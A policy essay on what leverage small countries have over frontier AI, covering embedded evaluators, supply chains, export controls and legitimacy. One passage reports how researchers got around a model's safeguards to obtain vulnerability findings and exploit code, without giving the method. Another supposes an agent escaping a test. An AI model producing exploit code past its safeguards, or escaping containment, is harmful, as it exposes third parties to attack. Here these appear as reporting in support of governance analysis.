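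Insurers could also charge more to cover a hospital that uses a poorly tested model, or refuse to cover it, though this is more an expectation than an established practice. They would need results they could compare across products and connect to actual losses. A report that doesn't name the tested models can't help an insurer do this or help a ministry choose a supplier.

Testing can benefit a government even if the developer changes nothing. Bąk, Sarin and Mak (2026) argue in *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture* that governments without their own expertise cannot negotiate confidently with frontier developers and may leave lawmaking to foreign consultants or companies. An official who has seen a model fail in the country's own language has a stronger basis for demanding a fix than one who has only read the company's marketing material.

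### The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI chose

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, with access similar to an employee's. Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same. Later that month both companies signed a White House accord, promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to NPR. This wording does not exclude a foreign public institute, but it doesn't give one a right to take part.

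The evaluators they went on to name are companies and nonprofits:

- **Anthropic** chose Faculty, the specialist AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator (Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*). It then gave employee-level access to six researchers from METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models.
- **OpenAI** signed agreements on 16 November with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, as reported by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

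None of these is a public institute. AISI can still test models under separate arrangements, but the new programmes have so far not given small governments access.

The terms for outside testers vary considerably. METR's researchers at Anthropic have company laptops, office space and access to internal tools. Anthropic cannot block their reports but can ask them to remove certain information, such as customer data or details of a model's architecture. METR can disclose these removals and say whether it considers them justified. SecureBio, a biosafety nonprofit that does narrower reviews, needs Anthropic's permission to publish (UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*). At OpenAI, Apollo can publish two reports. The company can remove confidential evidence from them, but it cannot remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable.

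Evaluators had to negotiate for this freedom. Both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish on 5 October, according to unnamed sources in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. A small institute that badly wants access would have little leverage to negotiate better terms.

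A public institute might be more independent in other ways. Accenture already runs a joint business group with Anthropic, while an institute would normally have no such partnership, although its government might hope for investment from Anthropic. Staffing would be a bigger problem, since Apollo alone is sending six people to OpenAI for four months.

In June, Amodei called for a stronger system, with mandatory testing by qualified third parties and a government agency that could block or withdraw dangerous models (The Decoder's *Dario Amodei's new essay reads like a Cold War playbook*). If the United States adopted such a law and accepted qualified foreign institutes as testers, a small country's findings could affect whether a model is released anywhere.

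## What can a small country withhold, and what can be withheld from it?

Frontier developers depend on other countries for supplies and funding as well as customers. Most of their chips come from Taiwan, the machines that print those chips come from the Netherlands, and some of their money comes from Asia and the Gulf. A country that supplies one of these things might bargain over how developers train and release models (level 4), even if it has no large market or AI law. But the United States can cut other countries off from the models, as it did in June 2026.

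### What developers need from abroad

A supplier country has leverage only if buyers cannot quickly find another source and its government can stop the supply. The replacement times below are rough judgements, since only an embargo would test them.

| Input | Small or mid-sized suppliers | How soon buyers could replace it | Who decides in practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Netherlands | Many years for the most advanced | The Dutch government, under American pressure |
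| Advanced chips | Taiwan, South Korea | Several years, as new factories open | The manufacturers, within American and domestic export rules |
| Electricity and data-centre sites | Norway, Qatar, United Arab Emirates | A year or more for a site in use; sooner for a planned one | The government grants permits, but the company chooses the country |
| Minerals | Chile and other mining countries | Months to years, depending on the mineral | Mining companies and refiners, many of them Chinese |
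| Skilled people | Many countries | Quickly, unless many countries act together | The workers themselves |
| Capital | Norway, Singapore, Qatar | Weeks or months | Fund managers, within rules their governments set |

The inputs hardest to replace come from countries with well over ten million people. Small states mostly supply electricity, sites and capital, which developers can find elsewhere. A government could cut the power to a data centre on its territory, but the next company would then build in another country.

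Most mining countries have less leverage than the importance of their minerals suggests. A chip contains very little of any one metal, so a manufacturer can stockpile enough for a long time. Many mining countries also export ore that another country refines, and the refiner then controls the sale.

Countries other than the United States and China supply many AI researchers but would find it difficult to withhold them. Abecassis and colleagues count 87 of the 100 most-cited AI researchers as coming from or working in these countries. That count includes a Canadian who has worked in San Francisco for years, whom Canada could offer a job but could not order home.

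### Dutch control over ASML

The Dutch company ASML makes lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on silicon wafers. It has a monopoly on machines that use extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, which manufacturers need for the smallest and most advanced chips, according to Fortune (2024). Its deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines are less sophisticated but still useful for many chips. With about 18 million people, the Netherlands is not a small state, and no small state controls anything as hard to replace as ASML's machines.

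ASML had a Dutch licence to ship an EUV machine to China. Secretary of State Mike Pompeo lobbied the Dutch government to stop the sale, and White House officials shared a classified intelligence report with the prime minister, according to Reuters' *Trump administration pressed Dutch hard to cancel China chip-equipment sale*. The licence expired on 30 June 2019, and the Dutch government did not renew it within the usual eight weeks.

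The United States could not easily have blocked the sale directly. According to eeNews Europe, it could stop exports with more than 25 percent American components, and ASML's machines had less. Fortune attributes the ban to American rules of 2019, but Verdict reports that the Dutch government has never allowed EUV exports to China, because of American pressure. The Dutch decision therefore made a real difference to Chinese chipmaking. But the government had already granted a licence, so it probably would have allowed the sale if Washington had not objected.

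The controls later spread to older machines. In September 2023 the Netherlands began requiring licences for the more advanced DUV models. The following month the United States published restrictions on some mid-range models bound for a limited number of advanced Chinese factories. The Dutch government then partly revoked a licence for two newer models, which affected a small number of Chinese customers, according to ASML's *Statement regarding partial revocation export license* (2024).

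For a time, ASML had to apply to Washington for export licences for some machines and to The Hague for others. In September 2024 the Dutch government took over licensing for two mid-range models, the 1970i and 1980i. ASML's *Statement regarding Dutch government's updated export license requirement* (2024) cites the American regulation that made this possible, which exempts certain lithography machines if the exporting country also controls them. The Netherlands regained the power to license these exports by adopting a control that the United States already imposed. Members of the Dutch parliament asked what this meant for the country's sovereignty.

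American officials also wanted ASML to stop servicing machines it had already sold. Chipmaking machines need regular maintenance, so a servicing ban can gradually disable a factory that bought its equipment legally. In January 2025 the Dutch prime minister, Dick Schoof, said the Biden administration had "pushed very hard" and that he expected the same from Trump. He also described the Netherlands and the United States as "aligned" on China, according to Bloomberg's *Trump to Push Hard on ASML Export Controls, Dutch Premier Says* (2025). The Netherlands may therefore have shared some American security concerns, which makes it harder to tell how much it acted under pressure.

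The Netherlands has now resisted a further step, the MATCH Act. This bill, which has support from both parties in the US Congress, would bar ASML from selling or servicing chip machines in China and put up to $9 billion in sales at risk, according to *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (IO+, 2026). In November 2026 the Dutch government formally rejected the bill, citing sovereignty and the economic risk to ASML (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). If the bill becomes law, the Dutch will find it harder to resist, because ASML relies on American parts, including light sources from its subsidiary in San Diego.

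All of this concerns machines for China. The Netherlands could in theory threaten to stop supplying the factories that make chips for American developers until those developers accept outside testing. But machines already installed would keep working for some time, ASML would lose its main customers, and Washington could withhold the American parts that ASML's machines contain. As far as is publicly known, the Netherlands has never made a licence depend on how anyone trains or tests an AI model.

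### Norway as a shareholder

Norway has about 5.6 million people and one of the world's largest investment funds, which the state built up from oil and gas revenue. The fund owns roughly 1.5 percent of the shares in the world's listed companies. Its largest holdings include Nvidia, Microsoft and Apple. As a shareholder in AI companies, Norway can question their directors and vote at their annual meetings, and neither depends on its laws or the size of its market.

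The fund has used its vote on AI at least once. In February 2024 it backed an American trade-union federation's proposal that Apple report on its use of AI and any ethical guidelines it followed. Apple's management opposed the proposal, which failed with about 37 percent of the vote. That was enough support to embarrass management, but Norway's shares made up only a small part of it.

A stake of one or two percent would rarely decide a vote, and at some companies neither would a much larger one. The founders of Alphabet and of Meta hold shares that carry ten votes each, which gives them a majority of the votes at their companies. The fund also invests mainly in companies listed on a stock exchange, so it has no vote at a developer that isn't listed. Singapore's GIC and the Qatar Investment Authority have invested in Anthropic privately, and such investors can negotiate their own terms. Neither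 has announced any terms on the safety of Anthropic's models.

The fund could also threaten to sell. But other investors would probably buy the shares, and Norway would lose its vote and possibly future profits. In November 2025 the Norwegian parliament suspended the fund's rules for excluding companies on ethical grounds while a commission reviewed them. The finance minister had warned that the existing rules might force the fund to sell its shares in some of the largest American technology companies. Norway's pensions and public budget depend on the fund's returns, so it has a strong reason not to use this threat.

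The Netherlands can stop an ASML shipment without owning the company. Its power comes from controlling the export licence and from buyers having no other supplier. Norway, by contrast, owns a great deal that others would gladly buy.

### The June 2026 suspension

The American order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline shows how quickly a host state can withhold a model. Both products use the same underlying model, but Fable 5 has strong safeguards for general use, while Mythos 5 has fewer and was available only to selected organisations for cyber defence. Anthropic received the order at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on 12 June, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including those employed by Anthropic.

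The government acted after Amazon researchers reported a way around Fable 5's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) argues that this added little danger, because several weaker models found the same vulnerabilities. One of them was Kimi K2.7, a Chinese model that the American order did not cover. This is Anthropic's own account, but it names the models tested, so others can check it.

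Anthropic then trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that detects and blocks risky requests. The company says the classifier stops the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also interrupts harmless coding work more often. Anthropic also offered the US government earlier access to future models for testing. On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve" Fable 5 (Gold 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). Users worldwide got a changed product (level 3), and the US government gained a larger role in testing future models (level 4).

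Fable 5 was unavailable for nearly three weeks. For an Estonian software firm, the damage was limited because Anthropic's older models, including Opus 4.8, stayed online. Companies whose systems automatically used the newest model had more to fix. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's briefing *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advised clients to find every tool that might send requests to the two models. It called the order the first known American use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

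The government approved renewed access to Mythos 5 for a set of American organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its international partners at the end of the month. A small country's cybersecurity agency may need such a model to find flaws before criminals do, and it cannot speed up the decision to grant access.

### The "trusted partners" scheme

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, from 15 to 17 June, while both models were offline. Some wanted a "trusted partners" scheme that would give countries or companies outside the United States access to advanced American models for cyber defence (iTnews' *G7 leaders vow closer ties on AI*). Most of the talks were with Lutnick on the sidelines of the opening dinner (The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*). Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission,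 argued that access was in the "mutual interest" of both sides because their financial systems were connected. The National also quoted the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, as saying that the technology's potential should be available to all countries.

The leaders' formal commitments were more modest and gave no country a right to use a model. They asked finance officials, regulators and cybersecurity experts to assess the effects of frontier models on financial stability, productivity and jobs. They also agreed to share data and work towards common standards for assessing models, according to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026).

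An American programme with the same name later gave selected companies access to the most advanced models before public release. The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes widespread uncertainty about how it worked. A bank in a small country might get access through such a programme without its government having any say. No small state belongs to the G7, and although the European Commission could speak for Estonia and Ireland there, nobody had a comparable duty to represent Barbados.

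Close allies have also had trouble keeping access. In September 2026 the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to Britain's AI Security Institute until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The administration had reversed this request by 11 October, according to a Telegraph story that Reuters relayed in *US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, without confirmation from the White House or the companies. The institute's access depended on a decision in Washington, whatever its technical skill, and a testing body in a smaller country would be at least as exposed.

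### Trade retaliation

A host state can also punish a digital rule by restricting trade in something else. Canada's digital services tax, for example, would have taken 3 percent of large technology companies' revenue from Canadian users, with the first payments due on 30 June 2025. On 27 June President Trump broke off trade talks and threatened new tariffs. Two days later Canada announced it would rescind the tax, and the talks resumed.

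There is little doubt about the cause, since Canada had defended the tax for years and dropped it the day before it would have collected any money. Canada has about forty million people and, like many small economies, exports a lot to the United States. The concession gave it little security. Trump raised tariffs on Canadian goods that August and ended the talks again in October, this time over a television advertisement.

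Washington might tolerate a narrow AI safety testing requirement more readily than a tax on revenue. But a small government still has to consider what its exporters could lose, including those that have nothing to do with AI. Singapore and Barbados have to judge this risk alone. EU members have some protection because they negotiate trade as a bloc, so the United States cannot easily make a separate trade deal with Estonia in return for a weaker AI rule.

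### Aligning with a host state

Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) describes four strategies: align with one of the two AI superpowers, specialise in part of the supply chain, share resources with other countries, or hedge by using AI from several countries. A government can combine them, although a close alliance with one superpower makes hedging harder.

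Singapore, Israel and Qatar have moved towards alignment through Pax Silica, an American-led initiative on technology supply chains. On 15 November 2026 they and six larger partners signed a declaration with the United States. The signatories promised to work together against the theft and smuggling of AI technology and to protect ports, energy systems and computer networks (VOA's *US, nine partners sign SI supply chain accord ahead of Trump-Xi meeting* (2026)). They also agreed to set up working groups on subjects including AI adoption and security. The Netherlands was expected to sign a week later, according to News' *US, 9 partners sign agreement to secure AI supply chains* (2026), though its government was rejecting the MATCH Act that month.

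The published commitments concern secure supply, so they might not protect a signatory from another order like the one in June. Signing them may also cause diplomatic trouble, since China's foreign ministry responded that it opposed closed, exclusive groupings. This is especially awkward for Singapore if it hopes to become the neutral certifier that Tran proposes.

Leicht favours a more specific bargain, "compute for access". A country would host data centres or help to finance them, and in return the developer would guarantee capable models for the government and set terms for local businesses. He wants governments to back these contracts, because an ordinary subscription lets the developer change its prices and models. He also co-wrote a report on how the United States could promote AI exports to allies, so he helped design the policy he is arguing for.

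Leicht distinguishes three risks for importers and suggests a different response to each:

- **Higher prices or worse service.** The country should be able to switch developers, which requires software that works with more than one model.
- **Reduced supply.** A developer may need its chips for training or for customers at home. Contracts with data centres in several countries reduce this risk, as does some domestic computing capacity.
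- **A complete cut-off.** The country can run its most sensitive systems in secure domestic data centres and keep a less capable model, such as one from Mistral, as a fallback.

Leicht considers a complete cut-off an extreme measure that would ruin the exporting country's credibility for a long time. The June order was shorter and was not aimed at punishing any particular country, so it doesn't disprove this. But other G7 governments responded by asking for more access to American models, which suggests that a temporary cut-off damages Washington's credibility less than he expects. A contract with Anthropic would not have protected those governments, since the company had to obey the order. A reliable deal would need a promise from the US government as well as the developer.

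Many small countries also have little to offer in such a bargain. Norway has abundant hydropower, and Qatar has gas and capital, but Barbados has neither cheap electricity nor much land. It would probably have to negotiate as part of a regional group.

### Specialising in a bottleneck

Specialising means becoming the best source of something that AI companies need. ASML shows how valuable this can be, but it took decades to reach its position, and the Dutch government could not have known how much AI would depend on its machines. A small country choosing a specialism today similarly has to guess what AI companies will need in the 2030s. It could more realistically build on an existing strength, such as a component, a testing method or a way of cooling data centres.

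A successful specialist also needs to stay under the country's control. Britain lost control of DeepMind when Google bought the start-up in 2014. A government can review foreign takeovers to prevent this, though a young company may then find it harder to raise money.

### Building a frontier model together

In the Oxford blueprint, Abecassis and colleagues propose that mid-sized economies pool their computing power and researchers to train a frontier model of their own. They estimate that existing, planned and attainable computing capacity will likely be enough to produce such models in the next few years, but that keeping up afterwards would probably take much more investment.

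A summary on the OECD's website, *Can mid-sized economies come together to build frontier AI?*, compares training a model to writing a book and everyday use to printing copies. The cost of training doesn't depend on how many people later use the model, so countries save the most by sharing that cost. Each country could then run the finished model on its own computers and keep its sensitive data at home. The summary cites CERN, the European particle-physics laboratory, and the aircraft maker Airbus as successful joint projects. Airbus is the closer comparison because it had to compete with an established American industry.

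The European Union has committed more than €20 billion to AI computing. Its plans include five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with over 100,000 specialised chips. If each chip matched an H100, the five together would have about 3 percent of the world capacity that Stanford HAI reported, although newer chips are more powerful. The €20 billion is close to the $20.6 billion that the blueprint projects for a single leading cluster in 2028. Europe could perhaps carry out one competitive training run if its members agreed to use most of the chips for the same model.

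Leicht considers success very unlikely. He argues that the most ambitious plans outside the United States and China would only match American capacity from a year earlier, while American companies keep building. He doubts that a new technique would remove the need for scale, because more computing power also helps in finding new techniques. He also worries about governments that spend a few hundred million on a national project and then put off negotiating for foreign models because they are reluctant to admit it has failed.

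The cost of keeping up depends on what the leaders spend. In January 2025, OpenAI and its partners announced plans to invest $500 billion over four years in the Stargate data-centre project. Estonia produces about 0.2 percent of the EU's economic output. If EU members split the cost of the blueprint's 2028 cluster by the size of their economies, Estonia would owe roughly $40 million, which it could afford. Its share of a project as large as Stargate would be about $1 billion, or around 2 percent of its annual output.

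The blueprint and Leicht therefore disagree more about what happens after a single model is built than about the model itself. In its caveat on investment, the blueprint accepts much of his point about a moving target. Its case is stronger if members mainly want a dependable model for hospitals, courts and ministries, which could be useful without leading every benchmark. Such a model would protect members against a cut-off and give a small member a say in how at least one advanced model is trained, but it would not by itself change what American or Chinese developers do.

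### Bargaining as a group

Leicht also urges middle powers to use their positions in the supply chain more aggressively and to negotiate together. Some proposals go further, with a coalition threatening to withhold supplies or market access unless the host states accept limits on AI development. A joint threat would be more serious than one from the Netherlands or Norway alone, because developers would have fewer alternative suppliers.

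Such a coalition is hard to hold together because each member gains by leaving. If ten countries hold back supplies, the United States can offer one of them reliable access to models or lower tariffs in exchange for resuming sales. That country benefits at once, while the other nine have lost sales and now have a weaker threat. Each member can foresee this, so it has reason to make its own deal before another member does. To prevent this, a coalition would need to compensate the members that lose most and penalize those that leave. The EU can do some of this because its trade rules bind all its members, but most groups of small countries have no such powers.

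## Why should countries that build no frontier AI have a say in its rules?

Most small countries have too little leverage to force their way into negotiations on frontier AI, so they have to persuade others that they belong there. Diplomats and philosophers offer four main arguments. First, people affected by a decision should share in making it. Second, states are legally equal, and a treaty binds only those that accept it. Third, countries outside the talks know about harms that the insiders miss. Fourth, governments follow rules more readily if they helped to write them.

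Having a say can mean three things, and an argument may justify one of them without justifying the others:

- **Consultation:** a country can submit evidence and opinions, and the negotiators have to consider them.
- **A seat:** its delegates attend the talks, see the drafts and propose changes.
- **A vote:** its approval or refusal counts towards the decision.

### When is a global institution legitimate?

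In *The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions*, Buchanan and Keohane (2006) call an institution legitimate if it has the right to make rules and to use penalties or rewards to get them followed. They argue that the consent of states is not enough for legitimacy, because weak states may have no real choice and many governments do not represent their citizens. They also argue that requiring worldwide democracy is too much to ask for now, because no institutions exist that could run it.

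Under their own standard of legitimacy, democratic states should continue to consent to the institution, and it should avoid serious injustice, achieve more than any feasible alternative and broadly keep to its declared goals and procedures. Outsiders should also get enough reliable information to criticise it, and it should be open to revising its terms, including whom it answers to. By this standard, an AI body could be legitimate without giving Barbados a vote, but it could hardly be legitimate if Barbados could not find out how it reached its decisions.

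Erman and Furendal (2022) argue in *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* that people who judge AI governance only by its results overlook how decisions are made. They assume that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum, and they conclude that much of today's global AI governance lacks properties that legitimacy requires.

The two views differ most over an agreement that works but is between few countries. If the United States and China agreed on release tests that prevented serious accidents everywhere, preventing them would count in the agreement's favor under Buchanan and Keohane's standard. Erman and Furendal would still ask why two governments had decided for everyone.

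### Does being affected justify a vote?

Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, used the first argument at the UN General Assembly on 24 September 2026. She argued that every state should have had "the opportunity to shape" AI's rules because AI will affect them all. *What Non-Western Governments Said About AI at the UN* (Jahangir and Hendrix, 2026) quotes her speech among those of eleven governments. The argument has three premises: decisions about frontier AI substantially affect people in Barbados, people should share in decisions that substantially affect them, and their government is the right body to act for them.

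The second premise is hard to limit. Goodin (2007), in *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives*, points out that nobody knows whom a decision will affect until it has been made, and that who is affected also depends on which options were on the agenda. The safe course would be to include everyone whom any possible decision might affect. He concludes that the principle, applied consistently, would give almost everyone a vote on almost everything. This seems absurd for most decisions, but less so for decisions about a model that people use in nearly every country.

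Robert Nozick raised a different objection in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). He argued that being affected by a decision does not by itself entitle someone to a say in it. If four men propose to the same woman, her choice will change all their lives, but none of them should get a vote on it. A developer could similarly argue that its model is its own business, however many people it affects.

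The comparison fails for some of those consequences. A rejected suitor loses something he never had a right to, while a hospital loses the use of its own computers if an AI agent disables them. People therefore have a much stronger claim to a say in a decision when it exposes them to serious harm they cannot avoid. Barbados can decline to buy a chatbot, but it has no such choice about an attack by an agent that escapes from a test in California. In July 2026, UN secretary-general António Guterres similarly described AI as an experiment on societies "without a plan and without consent" (L'Orient Today's *UN chief urges global AI governance, warns against letting technology 'vibe-code' future* (2026)).

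Even in these cases, a vote is only one form of protection. At a summit in Bridgetown in November, an interviewer asked Mottley whether a frontier developer should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank, and whether her government should have a "kill switch" to cut off access to a model in an emergency. She said yes to both, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026). Compensation and a cut-off right would protect Barbadians even if Barbados never voted on how the developer tests its models. But there is still an argument for giving countries like Barbados a seat in the negotiations, because negotiators from the host states have little reason to write these protections into an agreement if no likely victim is taking part.

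### Equal states and unequal populations

The UN Charter treats all member states as sovereign equals, whatever their size. Under treaty law, an agreement creates no duties for a state that has not accepted it. These principles prevent anyone from imposing an AI treaty on Barbados, but they don't give Barbados a vote on treaties between other countries.

If the United States and China promised each other to test their companies' models, Barbados would have no new legal duty, so they would not need its consent. The promise might still change the products Barbadians use, but Barbados would then have to object as an affected country, which is the first argument, rather than as a legal equal. Legal equality is a much better argument when an agreement would require Barbados itself to do something, such as report incidents or inspect data centres.

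The equality of states also conflicts with the equality of persons. Tuvalu has about 10,000 people and India about 1.45 billion. If each country has one vote, a Tuvaluan's share of a vote is about 145,000 times an Indian's. Small states can decide outcomes because they are a majority of UN members. Yet the 108 countries in the Forum of Small States would together have fewer people than India even if they averaged ten million each, and most are far smaller than that.

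Mottley's complaint about the Security Council shows how equality among states can be confused with equality among people. She noted that small island developing states are about a quarter of the world's nations but have no permanent seat (Walker 2026, *PM Mia Mottley calls for UN reform and climate action*). Those states have only a very small share of the world's people.

Votes in proportion to population would not help small countries either. Barbados would have about 0.003 percent of the votes, while China, a host state, would have about 17 percent. Negotiators could ignore Barbadians on every question without changing a result. A guaranteed seat would at least let a small population with its own laws and risks put its case before the others decide. This justifies giving small countries more of a voice than their populations alone would, though not giving Tuvalu as many votes as India.

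### What do outsiders know?

The third argument is that harms vary from place to place and local people often notice them first, so negotiators who don't hear from those people will write worse rules. A November 2026 brief from the UN's scientific panel on AI supports the claim that harms vary. According to allAfrica, it found that models perform far worse, and can be less safe, in many languages, from African languages to Caribbean creoles. The joint tests that Singapore helped to lead give a reason to think local people often notice harms first, since automated judges often missed problems that human annotators recognised.

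Small countries also have experience using AI. In Kiribati, AI monitoring of fisheries has helped recover about US$2 million in fines for illegal fishing. Kanni Wignaraja, who directs the UN Development Programme's work in Asia and the Pacific, called such results real wins, but within "a system the Pacific did not design", according to IPS News. Officials who run systems like this know which failures matter locally, and their knowledge could help those who decide what developers must test.

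A country can pass on this knowledge without a vote, since a test report on unsafe answers in Barbadian creole is just as informative if Barbados has none. The people who know most may not work for the government. A nurse or a linguist is more likely than a diplomat to notice that a medical chatbot misunderstands patients.

Consultation is weak because decision-makers can collect evidence and then ignore it. The PNAI (2026), a policy network on AI within the UN's Internet Governance Forum, therefore asked that people from developing countries be able to shape priorities and contribute to decisions, not just be represented. A delegate in the negotiations can object when a draft treats safety tests in English as sufficient. If negotiators had to publish a reply to each serious submission, a small country might get much of the same benefit without sending a delegate.

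### Do governments obey rules they helped to write?

The legal scholar Thomas Franck argued in *The Power of Legitimacy Among Nations* (1990) that states are more inclined to comply with a rule when they believe it came about through a fair process. If so, host states have a selfish reason to include other states in making the rules. Unlike the arguments from affectedness and equality, this one gives a country such as Barbados a claim to be included only if including it improves compliance.

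Whether the argument applies depends on who has to act. A rule on how developers train their models would apply to American and Chinese companies, and Barbados could do little to help or hinder their compliance. A rule on chip smuggling needs customs officers in transit countries, and a rule on open-weight models needs cooperation wherever people run them. The argument therefore gives the United Arab Emirates, with its data centres, a stronger claim than Barbados, even though Barbados may be more vulnerable.

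The evidence on compliance is also hard to interpret. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996) argue in *Is the Good News About Compliance Good News About Cooperation?* that states often comply with treaties because the treaties require little more than the states would have done anyway. A widely supported AI agreement might have high compliance for the same reason. A study would have to compare equally demanding agreements to show that participation improves compliance.

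### Does a government speak for its people?

Three of the four arguments share a problem. They are about people, who suffer the effects of AI, hold the knowledge and count as moral equals, but governments usually occupy the seats. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, a 2025 commentary from a Washington think tank, notes that wide participation raises questions about the influence of non-democratic states. A government that uses AI to monitor its critics could vote to keep the rules from covering surveillance, which would harm the people its seat was meant to protect.

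More than 1,500 organisations and individuals sent written submissions to the UN before the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva in July 2026. Governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with skills, computing and institutions) first. Most other groups put safety first, according to Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* and IT-Online.

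The difference is probably smaller than it sounds. Respondents to the questionnaire, which the OECD (2026) reproduced in its own submission, could choose up to four themes from a list. Both safety and capacity-building were on the list, so a government that put one first could also have chosen the other. Respondents were also self-selected, and the published ranking doesn't separate governments that host frontier developers from those that don't. The ranking therefore cannot show what governments like that of Barbados want, let alone what Barbadians want.

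In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance, a group of civil society organizations from poorer countries, asked governments to agree on "red lines", meaning AI uses that nobody should allow because they endanger human rights or democracy. Its *Priorities for the United Nations Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) also called for financing and capacity-building, as governments did, and for more accountability for large technology companies. These organizations are not elected either, so their disagreement with a government doesn't prove that the government disagrees with its citizens.

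One response is to reserve seats for governments and give others separate ways to take part. *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Davies, 2026) calls for the Dialogue to involve the public directly. *Guidance for the New Global Dialogue on AI Governance 2026* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, suggests regional consultations, open submissions and explicit targets for balance, so that people governed by AI are present as well as those who build it. Buchanan and Keohane's standard also supports including others, because it relies on outsiders who can gather information and criticise an institution.

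### Excluded countries want different things

AI came up in the speeches of 128 delegations at the General Assembly in September 2026, compared with five delegations four years earlier. Many governments complained of exclusion. John Briceño, the prime minister of Belize, which has fewer than half a million people, warned that badly governed AI could leave developing countries dependent on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere", according to The Straits Times' *At UN, developing nations call for bigger say in shaping AI future* (2026). They did not agree on what the rules should be:

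| Government | Position in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| Barbados | Every state should have the chance to shape the rules |
| Türkiye | Countries should move faster towards a UN convention on AI |
| DR Congo | The UN should host the dialogue, and a fund should help countries build capacity |
| Pakistan | Slowing frontier AI deserves serious thought, but a few must not use it to keep others out |
| India | Each nation has the right to develop its own models and decide how to deploy them |
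| Nigeria | Fear should not determine the country's technological future |
| Argentina | Governments should not regulate in advance, and companies using AI agents should have limited liability |

Of the seven, only Barbados is a small state. Finland and Norway, also among the seven, launched a more specific appeal for pre-release testing and independent evaluation. Leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries supported it.

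Pakistan's foreign minister, Ishaq Dar, called for guardrails and human control over AI at a Security Council briefing the same week. But he warned that a safety agenda could become a strategy of technological exclusion if a few countries set the pace while restrictions held others back (Geo News' *Pakistan urges human control over AI, warns against technological exclusion* (2026)). His worry is plausible, since a limit on chip sales might both prevent dangerous training runs and protect the leading companies from competitors.

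Jahangir and Hendrix describe Nigeria as resisting what they call a "risk-first approach". In its speech to the UN General Assembly, the Nigerian government refused to surrender its technological future "to paranoia" and compared AI to a knife, which can kill in an attacker's hands and save a life in a surgeon's (allAfrica's *Nigeria's Address At 81st United Nations General Assembly (Full Text)* (2026)). The government did not say which safety rules, if any, it would reject. Its own digital-economy bill would require AI providers to assess risks.

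These differences weaken any single government's claim to speak for the "Global South". They don't weaken the case for including each country, because one delegate could represent them all only if they agreed. Some campaigners support wide participation because they expect it to produce stricter safety rules, but it may not. If all seven governments in the table had a vote, Argentina would probably oppose the convention that Türkiye wants, and India might oppose any limit on developing national models.

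### The case for a smaller group

Negotiations among many countries are usually slow. A UN advisory body recommended a global dialogue and a scientific panel in September 2024. The General Assembly approved the terms in August 2025, and the Dialogue held its first full session in July 2026, 22 months after the recommendation. The Dialogue had no power to bind anyone. By comparison, the US Commerce Department took less than three weeks in June 2026 to take Fable 5 offline, negotiate changes with Anthropic and let it return.

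A text that everyone can accept tends to be weak. CSIS describes the resolution that set up the Dialogue as a "minimum common denominator" that left real disagreements unresolved. The resolution excludes military uses of AI.

The most serious risk is that the states hosting frontier developers refuse to take part, since rules on frontier AI can achieve little if the country with most of the developers ignores them. In September 2025 the United States rejected centralised control and global governance of AI at the Security Council and stayed away from the Dialogue's launch. CSIS concluded that this greatly reduced the Dialogue's relevance in the near term. A year later President Trump told the General Assembly that his country "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI, according to Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026).

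Yet it isn't clear that the United States objects to the number of participants. In 2024, under President Biden, it led a resolution on AI in the General Assembly, where every UN member has a seat. The appeal by Finland and Norway came from a much smaller and more like-minded group, and neither the United States nor China endorsed it (The Journal, *Burnham wants UK to lead on developing AI safety*, 2026). Excluding Barbados would therefore not by itself bring the United States back. The United States and China did agree on a channel for AI incidents (Center on International Cooperation, *From the General Assembly to the Security Council*, 2026), which suggests that a very small group can succeed on a narrow subject.

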